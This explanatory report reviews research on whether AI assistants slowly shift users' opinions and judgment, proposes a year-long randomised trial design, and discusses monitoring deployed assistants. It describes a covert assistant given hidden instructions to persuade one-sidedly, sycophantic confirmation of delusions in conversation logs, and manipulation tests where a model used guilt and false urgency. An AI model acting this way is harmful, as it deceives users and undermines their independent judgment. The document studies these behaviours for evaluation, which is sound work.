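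A few experiments report no fading, but their results don't rule out a fair amount of it. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports an experiment with 400 people on whether a reflective conversation with an AI makes people readier to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was 0.187 points both right after the conversation and two weeks later, but the interval around the change between those measurements was about 0.09 either way. If the effect had faded by a fifth each week (*r* = 0.8), it would have fallen by only about 0.07 over the two weeks, which is within that interval.

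*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) measured how far people's moral judgments moved in a chatbot's direction, both just after a conversation and two weeks later. The index of this movement rose from 0.087 to 0.158 between the two measurements, but it also rose after conversations with a neutral chatbot, from −0.020 to 0.030. The difference between the two chatbots therefore hardly changed (0.107, then 0.128), and with around 50 participants the second figure is very imprecise.

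### Four weekly debates in Italy

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) is a rare record of people returning to the same topic with the same chatbot. It contains 3,080 conversations with 770 Italian adults, who each debated climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics once a week for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four language models. After every session, participants rated on a 100-point scale how convinced they were of their original arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

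Other researchers can use these records to compare the models and to study how a debate develops over several weeks, for instance whether people repeat their objections or start using the chatbot's arguments. But they can't estimate how much the conversations changed anyone's views, because everyone in the study used AI. A heatwave during those weeks, for example, could have raised participants' concern about climate change. Four rounds of writing about a subject may also change a person's mind without a chatbot.

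The ratings of opinion change also don't show its direction. Someone who becomes more certain of her original view and someone who abandons it could both report a large change.

Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, and the researchers kept 770 of those, or 29% of the original group. Because the dataset includes only people who finished, changes in who took part can't explain a trend over the four weeks, as they could in the German university panel described earlier. But people who found the chatbot irritating or unconvincing may have been more likely to drop out, which would leave a sample unusually open to persuasion. Dropout could also bias comparisons between the models if more sceptics left with one model than with another.

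A study with repeated sessions can keep most of its participants. In the three-week advice trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 84% of the people with an assistant completed all 12 sessions.

The conversations were also unlike ordinary use. Participants had to write at least 50 words in their first message and continue for ten turns, with on-screen suggestions for challenging the chatbot. The chatbot had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the user's arguments and never let the user change the subject. This setup guaranteed that participants received the chatbot's arguments, which rarely happened in the American field experiment.

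### A small study that points the other way

Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) report in *When LLMs Manipulate* that the effects of manipulation last and that repetition makes them worse. They gave 120 people twelve tasks with suggestions from an AI, some neutral and some using tactics such as false urgency or appeals to authority. They measured people's responses immediately, a day later and a week later. After a week, the persistence score (from 0 to 1) was 0.61 for appeals to authority and 0.32 for neutral suggestions. People who had seen three or more manipulative suggestions recovered 28% more slowly.

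If this were right, *r* would rise with exposure, and drift could become much larger than the field experiment suggests. But the researchers calculated the persistence score from an epidemic-style model of how people become influenced and recover, rather than directly measuring what people believed or did after a week. Their measure of vulnerability combines compliance, trust and emotion into one number, so it is hard to say what a given score means in practice.

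Another problem is that each participant saw both neutral and manipulative suggestions, so the study could not show which kind had caused any change in general trust in AI a week later. The participants also came from academic mailing lists and professional online communities. These limitations are a reason to run a larger experiment that randomly assigns the number of manipulative messages, but they do little to weaken the evidence from a field trial of 3,160 people that measured opinion directly.

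### How far the field result applies

Several features of the American trial should have made covert persuasion easier than usual. The researchers picked an issue on which people hold weak opinions, paid participants to use the assistant often, and changed the platform to bring up economics. On a more divisive issue such as abortion, people would have firmer views and the assistant would have fewer chances to influence them, since abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations on the platform.

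A company could instruct its assistant to argue harder or more often, but users would probably notice. Even with the restrained instructions, people in the covert group were slightly more likely than the comparison group to feel that the assistant was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations), and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it measurably less during the trial, but they were paid to use it.

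Other features may have made persuasion harder. Consent forms warned participants that they might see persuasive information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT was less persuasive when people were told that it favoured the other party. The general warning in a consent form is much weaker, but it could have had some effect. The researchers also didn't train the model to persuade, and four weeks is a short time to build trust. People who already trusted the assistant moved a little more than those who didn't (0.060 against 0.021), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

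Eight weeks is also short. If about 84% of an effect remains after each week, as in the social media experiment, the effect would be three-quarters of the way to its plateau of about 0.045 after eight weeks. If a small part of each exposure's effect lasts, as the ten-month follow-up suggests, the same rate of exposure might bring the total effect to about 0.09 after a year. Both figures are far below the effect of one open conversation, but 0.09 would no longer be negligible across millions of users.

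The result applies least well to personal advice. The covert assistant had to wait for a chance to mention basic income, but when the accountant asks whether she should leave her job, she has raised the topic herself and wants the assistant's opinion. It is uncertain whether such advice has a lasting effect on her judgment, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable effect of flattering advice on humility or certainty. Still, the rarity of political conversations doesn't imply that influence on personal decisions is rare.

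An unintended slant doesn't depend on a chance opening either, since it could affect every answer on a subject. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), popular chatbots' summaries in reply to simple questions about historical events can shift people's social and political opinions, although nobody designed the summaries to persuade. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations with an AI also moved opinions without any instruction to persuade. Both findings concern what happens once people ask, so the accountant would still have to ask about history or politics often enough for the effects to add up.

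Political conversations with chatbots are fairly uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when about 5.75% of US conversations with its assistant Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting. An assistant that leaned the same way on every political subject would therefore have a chance to persuade in roughly one conversation in 17. It would have fewer chances if it leaned on only one issue. Each small shift could also push a person's general outlook in the same direction.

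Research on social media gives some idea of how a steady lean in the political material people see every day can affect them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed. After seven weeks, the algorithmic feed had shifted users' opinions in a conservative direction. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), one of the researchers puts the effect at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, two to four times the covert assistant's effect over a similar period. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) reports that the shift persisted after people returned to the chronological feed.

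X users see political posts without asking for them, so an assistant with the same slant would probably influence people less. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithms on Meta's platforms found no political effects, so not every feed influences its users this way.

One way to judge a change in opinion is to compare it with the effect of a balanced public discussion. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compared 4,088 conversations with language models to deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss an issue with balanced information before giving their views. The conversations shifted people's beliefs in much the same way as the polls had. If the accountant's views on tax change as they would have after a fair public discussion, her assistant may have informed her well. The covert assistant in the American trial had instructions to present only one side and hide its purpose, which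 would be objectionable even if it changed nobody's mind.

The trial measured what people thought, so it doesn't show whether a persuasive assistant would change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of AI model and type of conversation, and the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. Supplying information worked well for changing attitudes but not for prompting actions such as signing a petition. An assistant's effect on opinions of basic income may therefore not predict whether it can get people to sign something.

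## Designing a study that can detect slow drift

No trial described so far ran for a year with randomly assigned groups and regular tests of people's judgment both with and without AI. Such a study would be expensive, but it wouldn't need new methods. Suppose a large accounting firm plans to introduce an AI assistant and lets researchers randomly choose who gets it now and who waits a year.

Rohrer and Murayama (2023) advise researchers to start by defining the effect they want to estimate, because the design and analysis depend on it. Here, the effect is how much a year with the assistant changes an accountant's unaided accuracy and confidence, compared with a year without it. De Jong points out that measures of trust and reliance don't show whether people can still reason independently, so asking accountants how much they trust the assistant would be easier but would not measure this effect.

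### From baseline to follow-up

The researchers should test everyone before the assistant becomes available. The probes can use the score predictions and confidence ratings proposed for deactivation experiments, but each probe should have two equally difficult halves, one without AI and one with it. Everyone first needs a short lesson in using the assistant, or the comparison group would do badly on the assisted half simply because the tool was unfamiliar.

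The researchers then assign people at random. They could compare the assistant with no assistant, but other comparisons are possible and answer different questions.

| Randomised comparison | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant or no assistant | Whether AI use causes drift | The comparison group may use AI elsewhere |
| Free use or use only after writing a draft | Whether handing over the first attempt matters | People may ignore the rule |
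| Ready-made answers or hints | Whether the assistant's style matters | Misses any drift that both styles cause |
| Encouragement to use AI or none | The effect on people whose use depends on encouragement | Many people won't change how much they use it |

Earlier studies suggest which styles to try. In Li and colleagues' Othello experiment, people who thought aloud on at least 40% of their turns with the assistant later finished their solo games with 1.78 more discs than the comparison group (95% interval 0.69 to 2.84). They chose to think aloud, so they may already have been keener players. A trial could test whether thinking aloud itself helps by giving some accountants an assistant that asks for their reasoning before it answers.

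When researchers can't forbid AI, they can encourage some people to use it. For example, a firm could offer free subscriptions and training to a random half of its staff. Wu and colleagues did something similar in their puzzle experiment by randomly varying the price of hints, and people asked for more hints when the price was low.

The next probes come after 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, they removed the assistant without warning, so nobody could prepare for working alone, and gave both groups identical problems. Researchers can't keep surprising people for a year, but they can hold the probes on unannounced days.

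After the last of these probes, everyone goes without AI for four weeks and then takes another probe. Suppose the groups differ by 0.20 standard deviations at month 12 and by 0.13 after the break. About 65% of the effect remains after four weeks, which corresponds to a weekly retention *r* of about 0.90 in the minimal model. The estimate of *r* would be rough with effects this small, but the study needs the break to estimate *r* directly.

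### The growth model

A growth model describes each person's scores as a line over time:

score of person *i* at time *t* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*Gᵢ* + β₃(*Gᵢ* × *t*) + *aᵢ* + *bᵢt* + error

*G* is 1 for people with the assistant and 0 for the others. β₀ is the comparison group's average starting score, β₁ is its average change per year, and β₂ is any difference between the groups at the start. β₃ is the extra change per year in the group with the assistant. The terms *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* let each person have their own starting level and slope.

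*Power and sample-size calculations for trials that compare slopes over time* (Nash, Morgan and colleagues, 2021) uses the same model without β₂, because random assignment gives both groups the same expected starting score.

Suppose both groups start with 70% of their unaided answers right. After a year, the comparison group gets 74% right and the group with the assistant gets 71%, so β₁ is 4 and β₃ is −3. A study of only the assistant's users would show a one-point improvement, even though they scored three points lower than they would have without it.

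The group-by-time term β₃ estimates drift because β₁ captures whatever affects both groups equally, such as ageing, ordinary learning or a change in tax law. The follow-up is still needed to find out whether the difference lasts. The researchers can fit the same model to confidence. If β₃ is +2 for confidence and −3 for accuracy, a year with the assistant has added five points of overconfidence.

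*Tailored to you*, the five-day personalisation trial, used a model of this kind. β₁ corresponds to the rise in closeness to the chatbot, which was 0.15 points per session, and β₃ corresponds to the effect of personalisation on that slope, which was 0.03 points or less.

Drift also may not follow a straight line. In the minimal model with a weekly push of 0.05 and an *r* of 0.9, the difference between the groups would be 0.37 after three months and 0.50 after a year. A straight line starting at zero and fitted to the four quarterly differences would put it at 0.64 after a year and predict further growth. The researchers should also report the difference at each probe, which requires no assumption about the shape of the drift.

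### Growth curves and cross-lagged panels

Researchers who can't randomise often use a cross-lagged panel instead. They measure AI use and overconfidence several times and predict each from the earlier values of both:

overconfidence now = *A* × earlier overconfidence + *C* × earlier AI use + error

A second equation predicts AI use in the same way. A positive *C* does not by itself show that AI use makes people overconfident.

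That conclusion can easily be wrong. *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) used simulations to show that the method can produce spurious results when people differ in stable traits. For example, self-assured accountants may always use AI more and always be more overconfident, in which case *C* partly reflects this difference between people.

Two variables can be related in one direction across people and in the opposite direction within one person. *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations* (Usami, 2022) gives the example of exercise. People who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks, but a bout of intense exercise can trigger one.

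The random-intercept version of the method separates each person's usual level from changes around it. *Beyond access* applied it to the variety of older Chinese adults' digital use and their symptoms of depression. People with persistently narrower use had persistently more symptoms (the correlation between these stable levels was 0.56). But a change in a person's use hardly predicted their later symptoms (−0.01, interval −0.11 to 0.10).

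Even this version can't adjust for outside influences that change over time, as *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out, and it needs at least three waves of data. If the accountant gets a promotion, she may start using AI more and also feel surer of herself, but the model couldn't show that the promotion caused both.

Cross-lagged panels have another weakness for this topic. Usami explains that, unlike growth models, they aren't meant to describe people's average path over time or how individual paths differ. If every accountant used the assistant equally and became one point more overconfident each month, the cross-lagged estimate would not show the change.

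Usami warns that combining the two approaches may also discard the change researchers want to explain, if the model removes each person's trend before estimating links between variables. Cross-lagged panels are more useful for questions about order, such as whether people first feel closer to a chatbot and then disclose more, a question *Tailored to you* suggests for future work.

### How many people

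The standard formula for comparing two equal groups is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

The effect is measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from using a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists (80% power). An effect of 0.3 requires about 174 people per group, and an effect of 0.1 requires about 1,570. An effect of 0.034, the size found in the covert persuasion trial, would require about 13,600.

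A baseline test reduces these numbers because it accounts for some of the differences between people. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) gives the formulas. If ρ is the correlation between baseline and final scores, adjusting for the baseline multiplies the required sample by 1 − ρ². Subtracting the baseline score from the final score instead multiplies it by 2 − 2ρ, which is never smaller. The table gives the number of people needed per group for an effect of 0.1.

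| Correlation with baseline | Ignore baseline | Subtract baseline | Adjust for baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1,570 | 2,420 | 1,490 |
| 0.5 | 1,570 | 1,570 | 1,180 |
| 0.7 | 1,570 | 940 | 800 |

A correlation of 0.7 is optimistic. Across 20 medical trials, Walters and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.50 between patients' ratings of their own health before and after treatment, and it fell slightly as the time between ratings grew. Long tests of accuracy may give higher correlations. The 0.23 in the table is the day-to-day agreement Rahnev found for the skill-adjusted measure of self-insight on a test of 100 questions.

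A measure this unreliable requires a larger sample than the table shows. Random noise widens the spread of scores, so a real change looks smaller relative to that spread. If only 23% of the variation in scores between people is real, detecting a change of 0.1 true standard deviations takes about 1,570 ÷ 0.23, or 6,800 people per group, before adjusting for the baseline. Average confidence and accuracy are much more practical main outcomes.

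The researchers must also allow for people leaving. If they need 800 people per group at the end and expect to lose 36%, the share Rani and colleagues lost in their four-week news trial, they should recruit 800 ÷ 0.64, or 1,250, per group. With a correlation of 0.5, the number is about 1,840. Nash and colleagues note that this calculation overestimates the number needed when the analysis uses the intermediate tests, since someone who leaves after nine months has still provided several scores.

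### How many tests, over how long

Two tests per person are enough to compare the average change in two groups. In *Limitations of two time point data for understanding individual differences*, Parsons and McCormick argue that two tests are less suitable for finding out which individuals drift, and they recommend at least three. *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change* replies that two can work very well if the tests are reliable and far enough apart.

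A formula for the noise in one person's estimated slope helps to reconcile these views:

variance from test noise = (variance of one test's error) ÷ (sum of squared distances of the test dates from their average)

For tests at the start and end of one year, the sum is 0.5. Adding three quarterly tests in between raises it only to 0.625, which cuts the variance by 20%. Spreading the same five tests over two years raises it to 2.5, which cuts the variance by 80% compared with the original two tests. *Reliability of structural brain change in cognitively healthy adult samples* reports a similar advantage for longer studies. With three brain scans per person, detecting a correlation of 0.3 required an average of 565 people over two years but 205 over four.

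A longer study helps less if drift levels off after a few months, because the average slope then shrinks as the study continues. Researchers can detect this leveling off only with intermediate tests, which also preserve some data from people who leave early.

### Practice and uneven questions

People get better at a test by taking it, as every group did in Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiment. A comparison group that takes the same tests lets researchers subtract any practice effect both groups share. A practice round before the baseline also helps, because people often improve most between their first and second attempts.

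The unassisted probes could also weaken the effect they are meant to detect. If the accountant's skills are fading because the assistant does her depreciation schedules, a long unaided test every three months makes her practise those skills. The researchers could test a random third of each group only at the start and end. If the gap between the groups is larger among those people than among people with quarterly probes, the probes have probably preserved some skill.

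Differences in question difficulty between probes can look like drift too. The researchers could divide the questions into several sets and give them to people in randomly assigned orders, so that each set appears equally often at every probe. A hard set then lowers average scores by the same amount in January and December. In the news-judgment trial, which had no comparison group, lower scores could reflect either harder fakes or lost skill.

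### When people use the scale differently

Suppose the accountant rates her own judgment at 7 out of 10 in both January and December. Her opinion of it may be the same, or she may have changed what she means by a 7, which is called response shift. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* distinguishes changes in people's internal standards, in which parts of a thing they consider important, and in how they define the thing itself. The accountant might start judging herself against the assistant, or come to regard knowing when to ask it as part of good judgment.

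According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, the term "response shift" dates from 1979, when Howard and colleagues evaluated a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they said in interviews that the programme had helped. The researchers suspected that participants had begun to judge themselves by a stricter standard. They proposed a retrospective baseline rating (a "then-test"), in which people rate their present state and then immediately rate their earlier state again, presumably by the same standard.

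The two methods can give opposite results. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* gives the example of a patient who rates his health at 5 out of 10 six months after an operation. He rated it at 3 before the operation, but now thinks it was a 9. He has improved by two points if the baseline is his original rating, but worsened by four if it is his retrospective one.

The patient had also forgotten how anxious he was before the operation, so part of the difference comes from poor memory. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes* acknowledges that no valid method can separate a changed standard from faulty recall, and counts only shifts of at least 10 points out of 100. That threshold would hide most slow drift. An accountant also probably remembers her judgment from a year ago no better than a patient remembers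 his health.

Anchoring vignettes avoid the memory problem. At each probe, the accountant also rates a short description of a fictional colleague. Suppose she gives the same description a 6 in January and a 4 in December. Her standard has apparently become two points stricter, so the 7 she gives herself in December would have been about a 9 in January. Her opinion of herself has risen, although her self-rating alone doesn't show it. The correction assumes that she judges herself and the colleague by the same standard, which people don't always do.

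*Critical examination of current response shift methods* describes another approach, which looks for a growing gap between people's ratings and the ratings a statistical model predicts. This approach would be a poor choice here if the model based its predictions on people's test scores, because the drift we want to detect is itself a growing gap between how good people are and how good they think they are. Asking "How many of these 100 questions did you get right?" is safer than asking for a rating out of 10, because a count means the same thing all year.

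Questionnaires with several items allow a further check called measurement invariance. The usual model treats each answer as:

answer = item's starting point + item's weight × underlying trait + error

The researchers test whether the items group together in the same way at each wave, then whether the items' weights stay the same, and then whether their starting points do. Averages from different waves are comparable only if all three conditions hold, at least approximately.

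Carrillo and colleagues ran this check over their four weekly debates for a scale of trust in language models and another of enjoyment of thinking. When they required equal starting points, a standard index of fit fell by 0.010 for the first scale and 0.011 for the second. They accepted falls of up to 0.011, so both scales passed narrowly. The check can't distinguish a real change in the trait from people becoming stricter on every item by a similar amount, but vignettes could still detect that increase in strictness.

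### People who leave and people who use AI anyway

In *Tailored to you*, 1,107 people completed the first session and 999 completed all five. The dropout rate didn't differ reliably between the groups. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because people can leave each group for different reasons even when the rates are similar. Over a year, accountants who can't cope without the assistant may leave the comparison group, while those who dislike it may leave the group that uses it.

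The best remedy is to keep testing everyone, including people who stop using the assistant or break the rules, and to pay them for taking the tests, not for using AI. Researchers can also offer a larger payment for one last test to a random sample of people who left the study.

They should then work out how different the missing people would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose the groups differ by 0.10 among the 64% who stayed, and that the same share left each group:

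0.64 × 0.10 + 0.36 × *x* = 0, so *x* ≈ −0.18

The true average effect would be zero only if the assistant had affected the missing participants in the opposite direction, and nearly twice as strongly as it affected those who were measured.

The comparison group may also use AI at home or on a phone. If 80% of the assistant group and 30% of the comparison group use AI regularly, assignment has changed the behaviour of only half the people. An effect of 0.10 on those people becomes an average difference of 0.05 between the groups, and the required sample rises from 1,570 per group to about 6,300. If encouragement changes use by only 20 percentage points, the required sample rises to about 39,000 per group. This is the main reason not to rely on encouragement when a firm can control access.

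Removing rule-breakers from the analysis would make things worse, because they aren't a random selection of participants. Comparing the groups as assigned and then dividing the difference by the change in AI use is better, as Velez and colleagues did for covert persuasion. The researchers also need a good record of who used what. Wu and colleagues compared people's own reports of AI use with the logs, and *Tailored to you* checked that its results held after accounting for AI use outside the study.

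### A new model halfway through

Carrillo and colleagues kept each participant on the same language model for all four weeks. In a year-long study, the vendor may withdraw the model before the study ends, and even if it doesn't, the results may describe an assistant that nobody uses any more.

If the researchers can't avoid an upgrade, they could introduce it on randomly chosen dates for different accountants. In any given month, some people would have the new model and others the old one, so the researchers could separate the effect of the upgrade from the effect of the time of year. They could also use a saved copy of the original model for the assisted half of every probe. If scores with the saved model fall while scores with the current model rise, the improvement comes from the newer model and not from the people using it.

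### Reading a null result

A result that isn't statistically significant may mean that there is no drift, or that the study was too small to detect it. To tell these apart, researchers should decide before the study how large a drift would matter, then check whether the 95% interval excludes drift that large.

Researchers should choose the smallest effect that matters based on its practical consequences. If accountants' scores on a 100-question test have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is one extra wrong answer per hundred. A firm that handles a million decisions a year might well care about that. The table shows how to read four possible results if 0.1 is the smallest effect that matters. The intervals don't include any gain in precision from the baseline test.

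| People per group | Estimate of harm | 95% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174 | 0.02 | −0.19 to 0.23 | Inconclusive |
| 1,570 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.09 | No harm large enough to matter |
| 1,570 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | Some harm, possibly large enough to matter |
| 13,600 | 0.034 | 0.01 to 0.06 | Real but too small to matter |

The first two studies have the same estimate, and neither is statistically significant, but only the larger one gives a reason to stop worrying.

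*Tailored to you* set its smallest effect of interest at 0.30 in advance and used 5,000 simulated datasets to choose its sample size. For the group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations, the interval around the effect on self-efficacy runs from roughly −0.25 to +0.06 in the study's own standard-deviation units. A loss of 0.30 is therefore unlikely, but a loss of 0.20 remains possible and could matter a great deal if it grew.

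A null result also applies only to the amount of AI use in the study. *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025) describes a seven-week trial with many of the right features. Participants took the same intelligence subtests before and after four weeks of puzzles and reading tasks, one group had ChatGPT and the other didn't, and nobody dropped out. But the eight sessions totaled only four to eight hours, and the researchers didn't record how people used ChatGPT. Even a very precise null result from such a trial would be weak evidence about an accountant who uses an assistant for several hours every day.

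### Trials, field data and simulated users

In their August 2026 review, Mitchell and colleagues compare controlled trials with field data and simulated users. Trials can establish causes, but they usually last only weeks and lose participants. People who know that researchers are reading their conversations may also behave differently. A year-long study inside a firm would ease the problem of short duration, but it might change behavior even more, since accountants may worry that their employer will see their scores.

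Field data come from people using AI for their own purposes, often in huge numbers and over long periods. But companies hold most of the data, conversations can contain private details that people never meant to share, and outside events can distort comparisons.

Some field studies partly make up for the lack of random assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform, covering eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compared mathematics problems that were more and less susceptible to AI, and work done with and without supervision, and concluded that generative AI had reduced both study time and learning. If AI caused the change, it should be concentrated where students could easily use AI unnoticed, whereas a general decline in motivation should appear everywhere. These comparisons give much stronger evidence than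 a simple before-and-after comparison, although something else could still have changed for unsupervised students at the same time.

Simulated users are language models that play the part of a person talking to an assistant. They let researchers study dangerous situations, such as an assistant that reinforces a user's delusion, without exposing anyone to harm. They can also produce a year of conversations quickly. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulations become less realistic as they get longer, can reproduce stereotypes about the people they imitate, and can't reveal risks absent from the models' training data.

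Elapsed time is particularly difficult to handle. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions signs of depression ten times. In one conversation this might be curiosity, but over ten weekly sessions it is much more worrying. The amount of text may be the same, and language models often reason poorly about how much time has passed. A simulated accountant also has no skills that fade without practice. She doesn't sleep, forget or talk to colleagues between sessions unless the researchers add those things, so the simulation's retention *r* is largely whatever they assumed.

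Simulated users are therefore better for choosing what to test than for estimating drift. Researchers could run hundreds of versions of an assistant against them, pick the two or three that seem most likely to change people's judgment, and try those on real accountants. If the simulations fail to predict the accountants' first three months, researchers have no reason to trust the predictions for the rest of the year.

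## Monitoring deployed assistants for drift and persuasion

A company that runs an AI assistant can record what its users ask and what the assistant answers. The record doesn't include what users do afterwards, whom else they ask or how well they would have managed alone. Companies therefore know very little about whether their users' judgment has changed, even though they know a great deal about what might change it.

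### What conversation logs reveal

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for exchanges that could distort a user's judgment. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger Claude model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of risk.

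| What the exchange could distort | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant supports a questionable belief | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Value judgments | The user regularly asks the assistant what is right or wrong | The user hands over moral judgment systematically |
| Actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in many areas of life |

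A severe risk to beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks to value judgments and actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. A moderate or severe risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

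Rare events can still affect many conversations on a large service. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a service had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would pose a severe risk to users' beliefs.

In most of the conversations with a moderate or severe risk to users' beliefs, the risk grew as the conversation went on. Users typically looked for confirmation, got it and built on it, much as in the simulations of sycophantic chatbots described earlier. The assistant rarely made things up outright.

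The exact rates are less certain than they look. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "severe" as a match for "moderate". Small errors also matter because severe cases are so rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The first screening also lost slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, which would make the rates too low.

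Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a risk had come true. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some users had sent messages the assistant wrote for them and immediately regretted it. The researchers think these figures are probably a lower limit, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant.

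### Why a rising rate is hard to interpret

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied change over time in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. From late 2024 to late 2025, the share of these conversations with a moderate or severe risk increased, particularly after May 2025, though it stayed below 10%.

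The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping when they came out, and other things were changing too.

People had begun to use Claude for more personal subjects, but the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects, so this can't fully explain the increase. Users may also have become more willing to reveal that they were struggling, or more people who were struggling may have started using Claude or rating it.

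Changes in which conversations users rate could raise the share of rated conversations that carry a risk, even if the number of risky ones stayed the same. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, 600 of them to complain that the assistant failed at a task. If 20 of the other 400 carry a risk, the rate is 2%. If a better model then cuts the complaints to 200, users rate only 600 conversations, and the same 20 make up 3.3%.

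A company could avoid this last problem by rating a random sample of all conversations every month and keeping only the totals. It would need to use the same rating model throughout, because switching to a stricter one could make the assistant look riskier. Even then, the totals would not separate changes in the assistant from changes in who uses it.

User ratings are a poor warning system. Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk more often than to conversations in general. Approval was also above average when a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. It fell below average only for distorted value judgments and actions, where the signs of distortion often included regret.

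Users' approval of risky conversations could also cause problems in training, because companies train assistants partly on what people prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers by how well people are likely to rate them, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit risky answers from Claude. Choosing the highest-scoring answers didn't make risky ones much more or less common. On this test, training for approval wouldn't have noticeably increased or reduced the risk.

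### A risky conversation and a changed person

Suppose the accountant asks whether she should leave her job. The assistant tells her to resign and drafts the letter, and she replies "perfect, I'll send this". A rater would probably see a moderate risk to her actions. That evening she talks to her sister and decides to stay, so the log contains a risk even though her judgment is unchanged.

The opposite error is more serious for detecting drift. Over a year, she might ask 200 harmless questions about depreciation and lose the ability to answer them herself. Sharma and colleagues wouldn't count this as a harm unless the lost skill affected her grasp of reality or her ability to live by her values. They compare such losses to forgetting how to navigate by the stars once you have GPS. That is reasonable for their purposes, but it means a low rate on their measure is not evidence that users have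 kept their skills.

They also rated each conversation separately. Linking a person's conversations would show whether she returns to the same subject or delegates more to the assistant each month. But as Li and colleagues point out in their paper on social media and AI, even a complete history leaves out how the user interpreted the answers, what other advice she had and what else happened in her life.

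Another idea is to estimate a person's confidence or loneliness directly from her writing. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates are only weak, context-specific approximations unless they are properly validated. They may be even weaker here, because people who use an assistant every day may pick up its phrases or paste in its text. The accountant's messages could sound more confident in December than in January because she has started to write like her assistant.

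### Manipulation tests before release

Before releasing a model, companies can also test how it affects people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine such studies of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, investments and food supplements.

Participants stated a view, learned more about the subject and stated their view again. They could then act on that view in ways they believed had real consequences, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. A third of them learned from written cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the model, which had a secret goal of persuading them. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of this group, and told it not to deceive the other half or make up information.

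The studies measured propensity, which is how often the model used any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. They separately measured efficacy, which is how many people changed their beliefs or actions, compared with people who read the cards.

In the public policy studies, the only ones in which the researchers counted cues, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one when it had instructions to manipulate, and 8.8% when it only had the goal. The extra manipulation seems to have gained little:

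| Subject | Compared with reading cards | Effect of telling the model to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more beliefs and got more petition signatures | No reliable difference |
| Investments | Both versions changed more beliefs and persuaded more people to invest their bonus | Strengthened more existing beliefs, no reliable difference otherwise |
| Supplements | Mixed, with one version doing worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs | Reversed more people's preferences |

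In public policy, the model used cues more than three times as often without reliably persuading more people. Perhaps one-sided argument accounted for most of the persuasion in both versions and the cues added little.

People changed less in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it disparaged other groups or raised doubts about the world around them. The smaller change with fear may have arisen because the model used fear with the people who were hardest to convince. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of associations they tested.

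Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers have to measure propensity and efficacy separately. This seems right, because a company that counted only cues would miss a model that persuades millions of people with selective but polite arguments. If it counted only changed minds, it couldn't tell a good argument from a trick.

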